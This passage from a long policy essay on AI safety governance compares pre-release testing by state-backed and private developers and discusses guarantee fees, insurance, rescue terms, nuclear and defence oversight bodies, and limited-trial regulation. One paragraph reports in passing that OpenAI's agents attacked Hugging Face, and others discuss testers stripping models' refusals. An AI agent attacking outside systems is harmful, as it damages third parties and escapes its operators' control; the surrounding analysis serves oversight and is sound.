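| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Unknown for its own models | Cyber tests of GLM-5.3 | Promised; results unknown | Unknown, though it publishes some results on misalignment | Yes, including cyber tests |
| Outside testers before release | Unknown | Selected security partners, for GLM-5.3 | Annual outside review promised | Unknown | Yes |
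| What would stop a release | A red-zone result, under its framework | Not stated for GLM-5.3; its guidance says a red-zone result | A crossed threshold may limit deployment | No published rule by June 2026 | Serious test failures, but leaders can overrule the safety advisers |
| Release delayed or dropped | Unknown | GLM-5.3 weights, for two weeks | Unknown | Unknown | GPT-5.6, at the government's request; GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own tests |

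OpenAI, a private company, has the fullest record and is the only developer in the table known to have dropped a release because of its own test results. But a detailed framework from a private company doesn't guarantee restraint either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

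### Strength of the model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without announcing a safety delay, then held back GLM-5.3 two months later. The company had the same founder and, as far as is known, the same state ties both times, but GLM-5.3 was far better at attacking software. For this one developer, the model's danger explains the delay better than ownership does.

Other things had changed as well. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Hugging Face had investigated with GLM-5.2 because safeguards prevented it from using American models for the work. The US government seemed to be considering rules for open models, and Business Standard also cites a Reuters report that Beijing was thinking about limiting overseas access to China's best open models. Z.ai may have delayed partly to show both governments that it could regulate itself. That would be a response to state pressure, but a private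 company could respond in the same way.

If state-owned laboratories tend to build weaker models, a simple comparison of safety testing will make them look careless. A laboratory whose best model is a year behind may reasonably skip an expensive trial with biologists, because anyone seeking dangerous help could get more of it from a stronger model. For this reason, Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

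Being less capable than the stronger American models is a weaker excuse for open models than it sounds. Those American models run on their developers' computers, behind filters and account checks, so a criminal may not be able to use their full abilities. A less capable model with no working safeguards could be more useful to that criminal. A fair test would compare the open model, with its refusals removed, to what people can actually get from the American models.

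### Open weights and national law

All three Chinese companies in the Index release models for anyone to download, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their most capable ones. A company that hosts its model can reasonably put much of its safety effort into filters, monitoring and a gradual launch. For an open release, the important work has to happen beforehand and should include attempts to remove the safeguards. This makes a two-week delay hard to judge by its length alone. Two weeks of retraining attacks by skilled outsiders might be more useful than two months of ordinary checks, but Z.ai has not published what its partners did.

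Differences in national law also make the effect of state backing harder to isolate. The Index attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to China's regulatory environment, and its reviewers criticise all three for leaving safety to government guidance. They recommended exactly the same improvements to each, although only Z.ai counts here as state-backed. Comparing Z.ai with OpenAI would mix the effect of state backing with the effect of being Chinese. A comparison with Alibaba avoids this problem and shows almost no difference.

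DeepSeek scored little more than half as much as its two Chinese rivals, so law doesn't explain all the differences. American-owned companies' scores ranged from 0.65 for xAI to 2.66 for Anthropic. Management and company habits seem to matter a good deal, regardless of who owns the company.

### Testing that nobody publishes

Most of this evidence concerns what developers disclose. Suppose one laboratory runs 20 tests and publishes two, while another runs five and publishes all five. An outsider would probably rate the second higher, although the first ran four times as many tests.

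State ties could widen this gap. A state-owned laboratory might send its results to a ministry, which has good reasons to keep the details of a biological or cyber test secret, so the laboratory's public record would understate its testing. A private developer that wants to reassure customers and investors has more reason to publish, and may publish the results that flatter it. Secrecy could also hide that a laboratory with political protection had done very little testing, and outsiders couldn't tell from the public record which laboratory had tested thoroughly and which had not.

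Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes more about dangerous capabilities than many companies do, but almost all of its published results concern other developers' products. A rating based on the number of its reports would be high, while one based only on published pre-release tests of its own models might be zero. Neither rating would show how careful the lab is with its own releases.

### Whether ownership makes a difference

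These comparisons show no pattern by ownership, but there are too few cases for one to appear reliably. None of the three developers with state ties in the table had a confirmed safety delay until Z.ai announced one in August 2026. If G42 or Shanghai AI Laboratory disclosed an earlier delay, the count would rise from one to two.

Both state-backed and private developers sometimes hold back models. Z.ai, a government-backed Chinese developer, waited when it could have presented the same scores as a national triumph, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But the poor grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral make it hard to argue that private developers are generally careful.

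Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested 13 models from other developers and published ways to reduce some of the dangers, which is also a modest point in favour of public funding. But a country could have this benefit without owning a developer, since CAISI does similar work for the US government without building models of its own.

A better test of the effect of ownership would compare Z.ai and Alibaba the next time both have models of about the same strength ready for open release. The two work under the same national law, and outsiders could ask both who tested the model before its weights became public, how hard the testers tried to remove its safeguards, and whether any result changed the release date. This would still compare only one pair of companies, and it would provide little evidence about a laboratory that a government fully owns.

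## Keeping part of the loss with the developer

A government that guarantees part of a developer's losses can charge for the guarantee, as an insurer would. Whether the charge restores testing depends on how the government calculates it. When the government rescues a developer, it can also make the owners and managers bear some of the loss. Both methods work less well when the government owns the developer.

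### What a guarantee fee does to testing

In the earlier example, a guarantee covered half of a developer's $20 billion loss, and the developer cut its spending on testing from $104 million to $69 million. A 0.5% chance of an accident remained, so the government could expect to pay 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million. If the government charges the developer that amount as a flat fee, taxpayers no longer lose money on average, but the developer still spends $69 million on testing because the fee doesn't depend on how much it tests.

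The US government once charged nuclear plants in much the same way. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, explains that the government calculated the fee for its guarantee by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. A company could lower the fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running the plant more carefully.

If the government recalculates the fee as testing improves, so that it always equals the expected guaranteed loss, the developer again spends $104 million on testing. The fee is $50 million when the chance of an accident is 0.5% and $25 million when it is 0.25%. The developer therefore takes the whole $20 billion loss into account, half as its own loss and half through the fee.

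The other $80 billion of harm still falls on outsiders. If the charge covers that as well, the developer takes the full $100 billion into account and spends $184 million.

| What the developer pays for | Spending on testing | Remaining chance of an accident | Fee | Developer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the guarantee is free | $69m | 0.5% | $0 | $119m |
| The guarantee, at a flat fee | $69m | 0.5% | $50m | $169m |
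| The expected guaranteed loss, recalculated | $104m | 0.25% | $25m | $154m |
| The same, plus expected harm to outsiders | $184m | 0.05% | $45m | $234m |

The developer's total expected cost, which includes testing, the fee and its own share of the expected loss, is $15 million lower under the recalculated fee than under the flat one. A developer that can prove its testing works should therefore prefer the recalculated fee. The broadest charge would be $450 million for a developer that spent only $69 million on testing, and extra testing would reduce it to $45 million. The charge would give the developer the same incentive to test whether the government saved the money for victims or spent it on something else.

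### Estimating the chance of an accident

To set such a fee, someone has to estimate how likely an accident is after a given amount of testing. An estimate that is too high or too low overall may do less damage than expected. The developer in the example would spend $90 million on testing if the government put the chance of an accident at half its true value, and $124 million if it put the chance at double. Either is better than the $69 million the developer spends under a flat fee.

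An estimate that doesn't respond to testing is much worse. An assessor who looks only at a model's size will charge careful and careless developers the same, which makes the fee flat again.

A badly designed fee could discourage testing. If the assessor treats a model as safe until somebody finds a problem, a developer that discovers its model can help make a weapon pays more than a competitor that never looked. The assessor can avoid this by starting with a high risk estimate for any untested model and lowering it as the developer supplies evidence. Similarly, insurers tend to charge more for more uncertain risks, according to Trout.

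The record of nuclear insurers is fairly encouraging. Trout cites a 1981 study that used their premiums to infer that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 report for the US government had estimated one every 20,000 years. A 1992 review of what had happened found the insurers' figure more accurate. But that review relied on years of operating records from machines that changed slowly, and an AI model may be out of date before anyone has collected comparable records.

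### Who pays after an American nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident and divides the cost into layers. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says the limits were crucial to establishing the industry, and that critics call them an unjustified subsidy. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

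Private insurance pays first, covering each site for up to $500 million through a pool of insurance companies called American Nuclear Insurers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025. Trout reports that the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and can add a surcharge after a poor inspection. This insurance therefore rewards care directly, but a 20% surcharge would cost the owner only about $220,000 a year. The inspections probably matter more than the price, particularly because the law requires every site to have this insurance.

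If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. That makes a second layer of about $15 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives about $13 billion, apparently an older figure. A 5% surcharge can raise the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

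The owner whose reactor caused the accident pays no more into this pool than anyone else. An owner with a single reactor bears only a 95th of the cost, so the pool gives it very little extra reason to be careful. If a pool of 95 members covered the guaranteed $10 billion in the AI example, the developer would spend $70 million on testing, only $1 million more than with a free guarantee. With five members, the developer would spend $78 million, because it would bear a fifth of the cost.

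The pool also gives each owner a reason to watch the others. Congress added it in 1975, but Trout notes that the owners did not set up an effective body to police one another, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Because only four years had passed, this is only weak evidence that shared liability alone is not enough. The Institute became powerful. It once gave the regulator damaging information about a plant's owner, and the owner's chief executive lost his job as a result.

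The industry owes nothing above the limit. The Act leaves it to Congress to decide whether to pay victims more and doesn't say where the money would come from, though people often describe this third layer as a government guarantee. The Congressional Research Service compares the limit with the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors and has reportedly cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. An owner would still lose its reactor in a meltdown, so it has a strong reason to prevent one, but it has less reason to pay for precautions that would only make a very bad accident smaller.

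The government does promise money for accidents at reactors too small to join the pool. A plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would pay any further damages up to $560 million in total. A similar exemption for small AI developers would make sense only if their models were less dangerous, but a small company can release a dangerous model.

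No accident has yet cost more than the first layer of insurance could pay. Three Mile Island, the most expensive, cost the insurers about $71 million of the $140 million available at the time. Nobody knows whether Congress would keep to the limit after a disaster that bankrupted a major power company.

### Two proposals for AI developers

Trout's 2024 proposal would make the US government the insurer of last resort for AI disasters. Any developer that trained a model above a computing threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a regular survey how likely each was.

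Developers would want to understate the danger, so the survey would pay people for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. For example, if 40% of experts say a disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening, but they had predicted on average that only 20% would say so, those who gave that answer earn a reward. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so each respondent can expect to earn the most by answering honestly, provided that most others do too. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee.

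Trout suggests basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. That would discourage very large training runs, but two developers with equally large models could pay the same fee even if one tested far more. To reward pre-deployment testing, the government could collect part of the fee at release and reduce it for developers with better evidence of safety.

Trout's 2025 proposal relies on private insurance instead. The few frontier developers would have to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not buy it from their own subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge them. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the maximum payout each year, even for policies of a few hundred million dollars, compared with about 0.2% for nuclear insurance.

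Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. He therefore wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they didn't form one, the government would force insurance companies to create a joint pool. The members of a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to check one another's testing and to fund safety research together. A mutual might be lenient with its largest members, but a developer with four rivals on the board would probably find it hard to hide poor testing.

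Insurance cover of $2 billion is small compared with the $20 billion a large developer could lose. The proposal may help most when an insurer takes a danger more seriously than the developer does. Suppose the developer believes its untested model has only a 0.2% chance of causing the accident, when the true figure is 2%. It would then do no testing for that accident. If an insurer covered $2 billion of the loss and based the premium on the true figure, the developer would spend about $21 million on testing to lower the premium, which is still far too little.

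### Objections to insurance

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one, given insurers' record with cyberattacks. Trout accepts that telling them apart will be difficult. Insurers have also missed whole categories of risk. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

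Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain protections, even if they can't price the danger exactly. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to base premiums on tests of the AI systems, because the technology changes too quickly for accident records to be a good guide. They suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests for weapons and cyber capabilities. These measures are reasonable for known dangers but do less to support the search for unknown failures, which a fixed set of tests can crowd out.

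Insurers may also fail to look closely at their customers' safety practices. According to Trout, some have helped customers complete box-ticking exercises or hide damaging information, because avoiding a lawsuit saves an insurer as much money as avoiding an accident. Some insurers already seem complacent about AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

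Evidence from pollution insurance suggests that insurers put more effort into managing large risks. Trout cites studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to make them more careful. He also favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not negligent, because it makes legal manoeuvres less useful. The pollution studies are a good argument for insuring catastrophes separately, but the insurers in them could learn from previous spills and leaks.

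The harm may also be too large for anyone to compensate. Trout estimates that any company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage from commercial insurers, a fifth of the harm in the example. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that some AI disasters would exceed any single country's capacity to respond and compensate. Tran also questions why governments should spend public money underwriting private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good.

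A fee can still encourage testing when nobody could pay for the accident. Under the broadest charge in the example, the developer pays $45 million before the model causes any harm, and the government doesn't have to collect $90 billion from it afterwards. This answers the objection as it applies to prevention, but victims would still go largely uncompensated if the government couldn't afford to help them.

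### Terms for a rescue

A government that has charged nothing in advance can still attach conditions when a developer needs saving. In the earlier example, where shareholders stood to lose $12 billion of the $20 billion, the developer would spend $78 million on testing if a rescue wiped out the shareholders but repaid lenders. It would spend $67 million if the government let the shareholders keep a fifth of their investment, and only $44 million if they thought there was a 50% chance that the government would relent and save their whole investment.

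A government's threat to impose harsh terms in a rescue is more believable than a threat to refuse help, because it can cancel the developer's old shares, so that shareholders bear the loss, while customers keep their service. The government might still spare the shareholders if many voters held the shares through their pensions, or if it feared a wider fall in the stock market.

After the financial crisis, the US Congress wrote terms of this kind into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. When the government takes over a large failing financial company under the Act, shareholders are repaid last, the managers responsible lose their jobs, and the government can recover up to two years' pay from executives who were substantially responsible. The Act also stopped the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans designed to save a single company. An AI developer would not normally count as a financial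 company, so Congress would need to pass a similar law for AI, preferably before anyone needed a rescue.

Governments can relax such limits in an emergency. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, regulators used an exception in banking law to protect all its depositors, including those with more than the insured limit of $250,000. They did not protect shareholders, and they removed senior managers. This is only one case, but it suggests that a government may rescue a company's customers without protecting its owners and managers. The White House's help for Nvidia's chief executive in 2026 suggests the opposite.

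Recovering executives' pay after an accident is a weaker deterrent than it sounds. Suppose a chief executive receives a $1 million bonus for launching early by cutting the testing budget from $104 million to $69 million, which raises the chance of an accident by a quarter of a percentage point. If the government would take back $30 million of pay after an accident, the cut costs the chief executive only $75,000 on average. The penalty would have to be $400 million to cancel out the bonus. Recovering pay would work better if the government could also do it before any accident, when it found that a company had neglected its tests.

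### When the government is the owner

A government that owns a developer already bears its losses, but the developer's managers don't. A guarantee fee does little to change that if the ministry covers it in the developer's next budget, because the fee, like a fine, then only moves public money between accounts. Wiping out the shareholders is also no threat when the state is the main shareholder.

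A fee can still have some effect if the ministry refuses to refund it, because the laboratory then has less to spend on computers and staff. An outside insurer might have more effect, because its premium would be a real cost to the government, and if it doubled, ministers would have to explain why. But a government that insured its own laboratory would be like a company insured by its own subsidiary, an arrangement that Trout's proposal rules out.

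The US Department of Energy offers a partial model of how people can have something to lose even when the government pays for all the damage. Private contractors run the department's nuclear facilities, and the government covers their entire liability for a nuclear accident, up to a legal limit of $16.6 billion. The Congressional Research Service explains that the department can still fine contractors for breaking safety rules, though a nonprofit contractor's fines can't exceed its management fee for the contract. Contractors' employees and directors can also face criminal charges if they break the rules "knowingly and willfully".

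A public AI laboratory could apply the same idea to its director's pay. The director might earn $400,000 a year, with another $100,000 held back for three years. The director would receive it if auditors confirmed that the laboratory had completed its planned tests and reported the results fully. Payment would not depend on the model passing, because that would encourage the director to choose easy tests. Auditors could judge the search for unknown failures by planting a hidden fault in a copy of the model and seeing whether the laboratory's testers found it.

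A director whom ministers can dismiss for missing a launch date also has a strong reason to cut testing. The government could appoint directors for five years and allow ministers to remove them for failing an audit, but not for delaying a release. It could also withhold part of the next year's computing budget until the laboratory passes its audit. The money for testing should be exempt, because a laboratory that has tested badly needs to test more.

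China's rule tying officials' promotion to workplace deaths suggests that personal incentives can work, though enforcement seems to have weakened on pollution, which the rule's targets didn't cover. Similarly, a laboratory director judged by an audit might neglect whatever the auditors didn't examine. These incentives would also fail if a minister in a hurry could choose the auditors or set aside their findings.

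## Independent testing and separation of owner from regulator

A government that owns or backs an AI developer can also protect testing by assigning it to people the owner doesn't control. The United States has tried this with nuclear power, nuclear weapons plants and military equipment. All three bodies it created have lost staff, members or legal protection since 2025, so they are evidence of both what independent testing can do and how a government can weaken it.

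### The Atomic Energy Commission's cooling tests

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff out of the general manager's office, but the staff and the general manager still answered to the same commissioners.

The conflict showed in the AEC's work on emergency cooling systems, which flood a reactor's core with water if a pipe breaks. The AEC planned an experimental reactor in Idaho to study such accidents. It then diverted money from that project to the fast breeder reactor, a new design that its chairman called "a priority national goal", according to a history published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The regulatory staff complained without success.

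In small preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971, steam pressure kept the emergency cooling water away from the simulated core, and about 90% of the water ran out through the break. The simulated core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result didn't prove that real cooling systems would fail. But nobody had expected it, and the AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. At the time, the AEC was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor, and electricity companies were pressing it for faster licences. Still, it responded to the tests in June 1971 with new cooling rules that could force some plants to run at lower power.

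Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. Two agencies replaced it in January 1975, one to develop nuclear energy and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to regulate it (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC's *Our History* notes that supporters and critics of nuclear power both wanted the split. Nixon had asked for a separate agency partly because he hoped it would license plants faster.

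Only the NRC's commissioners can license a reactor, so officials who wanted more reactors could no longer overrule the people who judged their safety. The split didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island four years later. A valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The NRC emphasized operator training much more afterwards, which suggests that even an independent regulator had paid too little attention to it.

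### Advice without orders at nuclear weapons plants

The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants stayed largely outside this system, and the department mostly regulated itself. After several well-known accidents, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to win public trust in the weapons work, according to The Spokesman-Review.

The board has five expert members and can't write rules or impose penalties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says the law gives the board's advice weight in other ways. The board publishes its recommendations, the energy secretary must answer them in writing, and Congress receives a report every year. DNFSB's *Board Tools* also lists investigations and public hearings.

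The board can therefore make a problem hard to ignore, but it can't make the Department of Energy fix it. In October 2025, the board concluded that the department was putting new capabilities ahead of safety work at the Los Alamos plutonium facility, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. Some of the facility's safety calculations depended on assumptions that nobody could verify. Earlier that year, the department had told the board that it couldn't say when it would finish three overdue tasks from a recommendation.

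The board and the department have also argued for years about access. In May 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's contact with its contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. The board's chairman told reporters that the department had pushed the order through without the board's formal comments (Insurance Journal, 2018). A 2022 agreement was supposed to settle the matter, but in July 2026 the board wrote to Congress that the department was breaking it and still withholding information (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says*, 2026).

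The board had also lost its quorum soon after the Los Alamos report. A president who finds such a board inconvenient can leave its seats empty, which has much the same effect as abolishing it.

### Weapons tests inside the Pentagon

The American armed services used to judge the weapons they wanted to buy largely by their own tests, and a bad result could end a programme the service favoured. In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The director approves the test plans for major weapons and has a legal right to the data.

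A service can't normally begin full production of a major weapon until the director has reported on its tests. Production may still go ahead even if the report is damning, so the director can delay production but can't veto it.

The office had an early success with the Sergeant York, an army anti-aircraft gun. The director reported in 1985 that the gun didn't protect troops adequately in simulated combat, and the defence secretary cancelled it after the Pentagon spent about $1.8 billion. The rule has a large gap, though, because it allows limited production before the report. Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 F-35 fighters before the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024. An AI rule that exempted "previews" could have the same weakness if a preview had millions of users.

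In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year. The office's duties are set by law, so he couldn't abolish it, but the law didn't guarantee it enough staff to carry them out.

### Protections that lasted and protections that didn't

| | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
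|---|---|---|---|
| Budget separate from the body it checks | Yes, though the White House reviews it | Yes | No |
| Protected tenure | Until June 2026 | Fixed terms, but protection from dismissal is uncertain | No, though the president must tell Congress the reasons for a dismissal |
| Legal right of access | Yes | Yes, but the Energy Department disputes its extent | Yes |
| Publication | Most findings | Recommendations, except for secrets | Annual report, except for secrets |
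| Power to stop | Can refuse a licence | None | Can delay full production until the report is ready |

Publication seems to be the most durable of these protections. The safety board lost access and then its quorum, but outsiders know about both because the board could complain in public. The AEC's regulatory staff could not complain publicly about the cooling tests. The Pentagon's experience is the best argument for a separate budget, since the person who cut the testing office also ran the department whose weapons the office tests.

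Protected tenure has become much harder to provide in the United States. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists the NRC among other affected agencies. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve.

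The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) interprets the Supreme Court's decision overruling *Humphrey's Executor* as letting Congress protect agency leaders from dismissal only at the Federal Reserve and at agencies that exercise no executive power. If that is right, Congress must choose between giving an AI testing body the power to block a release and protecting its leaders from dismissal. The law firm Paul, Weiss, however, considers the limits of the ruling unclear in its *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*.

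Congress could perhaps avoid this problem by copying the weapons rule and forbidding developers to release certain models until an advisory board has published its report. The board's members would not decide whether to release a model, so they might keep their protection. A court could still object that issuing a report with such consequences is an exercise of executive power.

Tenure may also matter less than the ruling's critics think. In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Stein argues that the NRC was never fully independent, since presidents choose its members and approve its budget. He considers the agency's separate layers of review more important. Its staff evaluate each reactor, and a committee of outside experts publishes its own advice, before the commissioners vote. A president who wanted to push through a bad design would have to dismiss commissioners in public and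 override two written opinions. But the White House dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, four years before his term ended.

Stein also shows that independence can slow a regulator down. Since 2019 the commissioners have taken an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60 days. A nine-month delay would be intolerable for AI developers, whose models soon go out of date.

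A strict outside regulator may also lead companies to do less safety work of their own. The Regulatory Review argues that the nuclear industry came to depend on the NRC's caution, and that many companies lost the skill to analyse risks themselves. An AI developer that expected a government institute to find every serious fault might cut its own testing. The institute could discourage this by reviewing the developer's results first and publishing any serious fault the developer missed.

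### The OECD guidelines

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, sets out the usual standard in its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*. The guidelines call for a clear separation between the state's role as owner and its other roles, particularly market regulation. Under the guidelines, governments should put their shareholdings under one ownership body, or at least coordinate them centrally. They should also publish their goals for each company and let its board run it. State-owned companies should obey the same laws as their competitors.

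A ministry that owned an AI developer and also set its safety tests would fall short of this standard. To meet it, the government might have the finance ministry hold the shares and a separate regulator set the tests. The government would then lose one advantage of ownership, the power to order extra tests informally, but it could include thorough testing among the company's published objectives.

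The guidelines don't bind governments. They deal mainly with fair competition between public and private companies, so they fit a state-owned company that sells AI services better than a public laboratory that sells nothing. Governments also often fail to follow such advice. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes state ownership of AI, quotes OECD reports that state-owned companies "suffer from undue hands-on and politically motivated ownership interference".

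### What the AI institutes can require

CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute both test advanced models, often before release and with the developer's agreement. Neither can demand access to an unreleased model, insist on more time for testing or block a launch. Early government access under the American order of June 2026 is voluntary. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill that would give the institute such powers.

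Both institutes can still tell developers about faults, publish their findings and examine any model that is already public, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A developer may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that is its customer. However, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, so the delay is weak evidence of what CAISI could achieve alone.

CAISI would be in an awkward position if the government bought shares in AI developers. It is part of the Commerce Department, which, according to CBS News, also arranged the government's stakes in the chipmakers Intel and GlobalFoundries. If the department also arranged an investment in OpenAI, the commerce secretary would be responsible for both the shares and the tests.

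In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could learn things a visitor with two weeks' access would miss, such as how managers respond when testers disagree.

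The value of outside evaluators will depend on the terms they work under. The nuclear safety board has a legal right of access and has still spent years arguing over it, so evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill are in a weaker position. They would be more credible if they had a fixed contract, were paid by someone other than the developer, and could publish without its approval. A state-owned laboratory could admit evaluators on the same terms, and a law could prevent its ministry from removing them after a bad report.

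Later that month, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still help outsiders a little, because they can check whether a company has appointed an auditor. But an auditor's report can't by itself stop a release.

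### Whether a government institute could fail a government model

Suppose a ministry owns the laboratory that built the country's best model, and a public institute finds that the model helps people make biological weapons. The institute's staff may know that publishing the result will embarrass the ministers who fund them.

The NRC has faced a similar problem with the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). The TVA shut down all five of its working reactors in 1985 because of safety problems, and the NRC kept them closed until it was satisfied with the repairs. The first restarted in 1988, and one stayed shut until 2007. This is strong evidence that one public body can halt another's operations, even at great expense. But the country had many other power stations, while a government might have only one leading AI laboratory.

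Even occasional interference would make the institute's approval less reliable. Suppose it tests 100 models, ten of which have a serious fault, and its tests detect eight of the ten. If it fails all eight, it passes 92 models, of which two, or about 2%, are seriously faulty. If ministers persuade it to pass four of those eight, it passes 96 models, of which six, or about 6%, are seriously faulty. An approved model is then nearly three times as likely to have a serious fault. Because users can't tell which approvals were influenced, they have reason to doubt all of them.

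The institute could make interference harder by publishing the test method and the score that counts as failing before it sees the model, then publishing the result on a fixed date. This would work for known dangers such as cyberattacks, but would help less in the search for unknown failures.

A government could also invite another country's institute to test the model. British testers, for example, would have little reason to protect an American state laboratory, and their managers would not answer to the American president. But the laboratory might reasonably refuse to share its most sensitive weapons results with foreigners, so this option is more realistic between close allies and for tests that don't involve secrets.

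### Limited testing followed by approval

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) proposes that the regulator first decide whether a model is safe enough to release to everyone or needs a limited trial, and cap the number of users in any trial. After seeing the trial results, the regulator would either approve a full release or make the developer withdraw the model.

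In this theory, a trial can harm people outside it, so a larger trial is not always better. Suppose a model has a million potential users, and a trial with 100,000 of them would certainly reveal how harmful it is. A smaller trial might reveal nothing, in which case the regulator would keep the model off the market. Each person in the trial adds $100 of expected harm to society, after subtracting the benefits of use. A trial that reveals how harmful the model is is worth $10 million on average, because it lets the regulator release the model only if it does more good than harm.

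| People in the trial | Chance of learning the truth | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | $3.2m | $1.0m | $2.2m |
| 25,000 | 50% | $5.0m | $2.5m | $2.5m |
| 50,000 | 71% | $7.1m | $5.0m | $2.1m |
| 100,000 | 100% | $10.0m | $10.0m | $0 |

The best trial here has 25,000 people. In general, its size is

μ = κ·(α·Λ·N/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. N is the number of potential users, κ is the number needed to be sure of learning the truth, and α describes how the chance of learning rises with the size of the trial. Λ is the expected later benefit per potential user divided by the expected harm per person in the trial. In the example α is 0.5, and Λ is $10 divided by $100, or 0.1.

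Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are at least as optimistic about harm as the rest of society. If the developer estimated the harm at only $50 per person in the trial and agreed about everything else, it would want to include all 100,000 people. The regulator therefore has to limit the size of the trial as well as decide what happens after it.

Taxes work less well in this theory. A developer that underestimates the harm will take too much risk even if it must pay for any harm afterwards. The regulator could charge for expected harm in advance, but the right charge for a trial depends on the developer's private beliefs, and the developer can lower the charge by pretending to be more worried than it is. Limited liability adds to the problem. A direct limit on users avoids these difficulties.

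The scheme has weaknesses for the most dangerous models. It assumes that the developer can withdraw the model after the trial, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. A trial may also miss rare misuse. If one user in a million would try to make a weapon, a trial with 25,000 people has only about a 2.5% chance of including one. Guerreiro and colleagues also count attacks by hired experts as trials, and for this danger the experts would probably be more useful than thousands of ordinary users.

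An earlier version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2024), also let the developer choose how novel a model to build. Trials and approval then no longer guaranteed the best outcome, because the developer might choose a model that was too risky or too cautious. A state owner could in principle correct this by deciding what its laboratory builds.

### When the developer and the regulator share an owner

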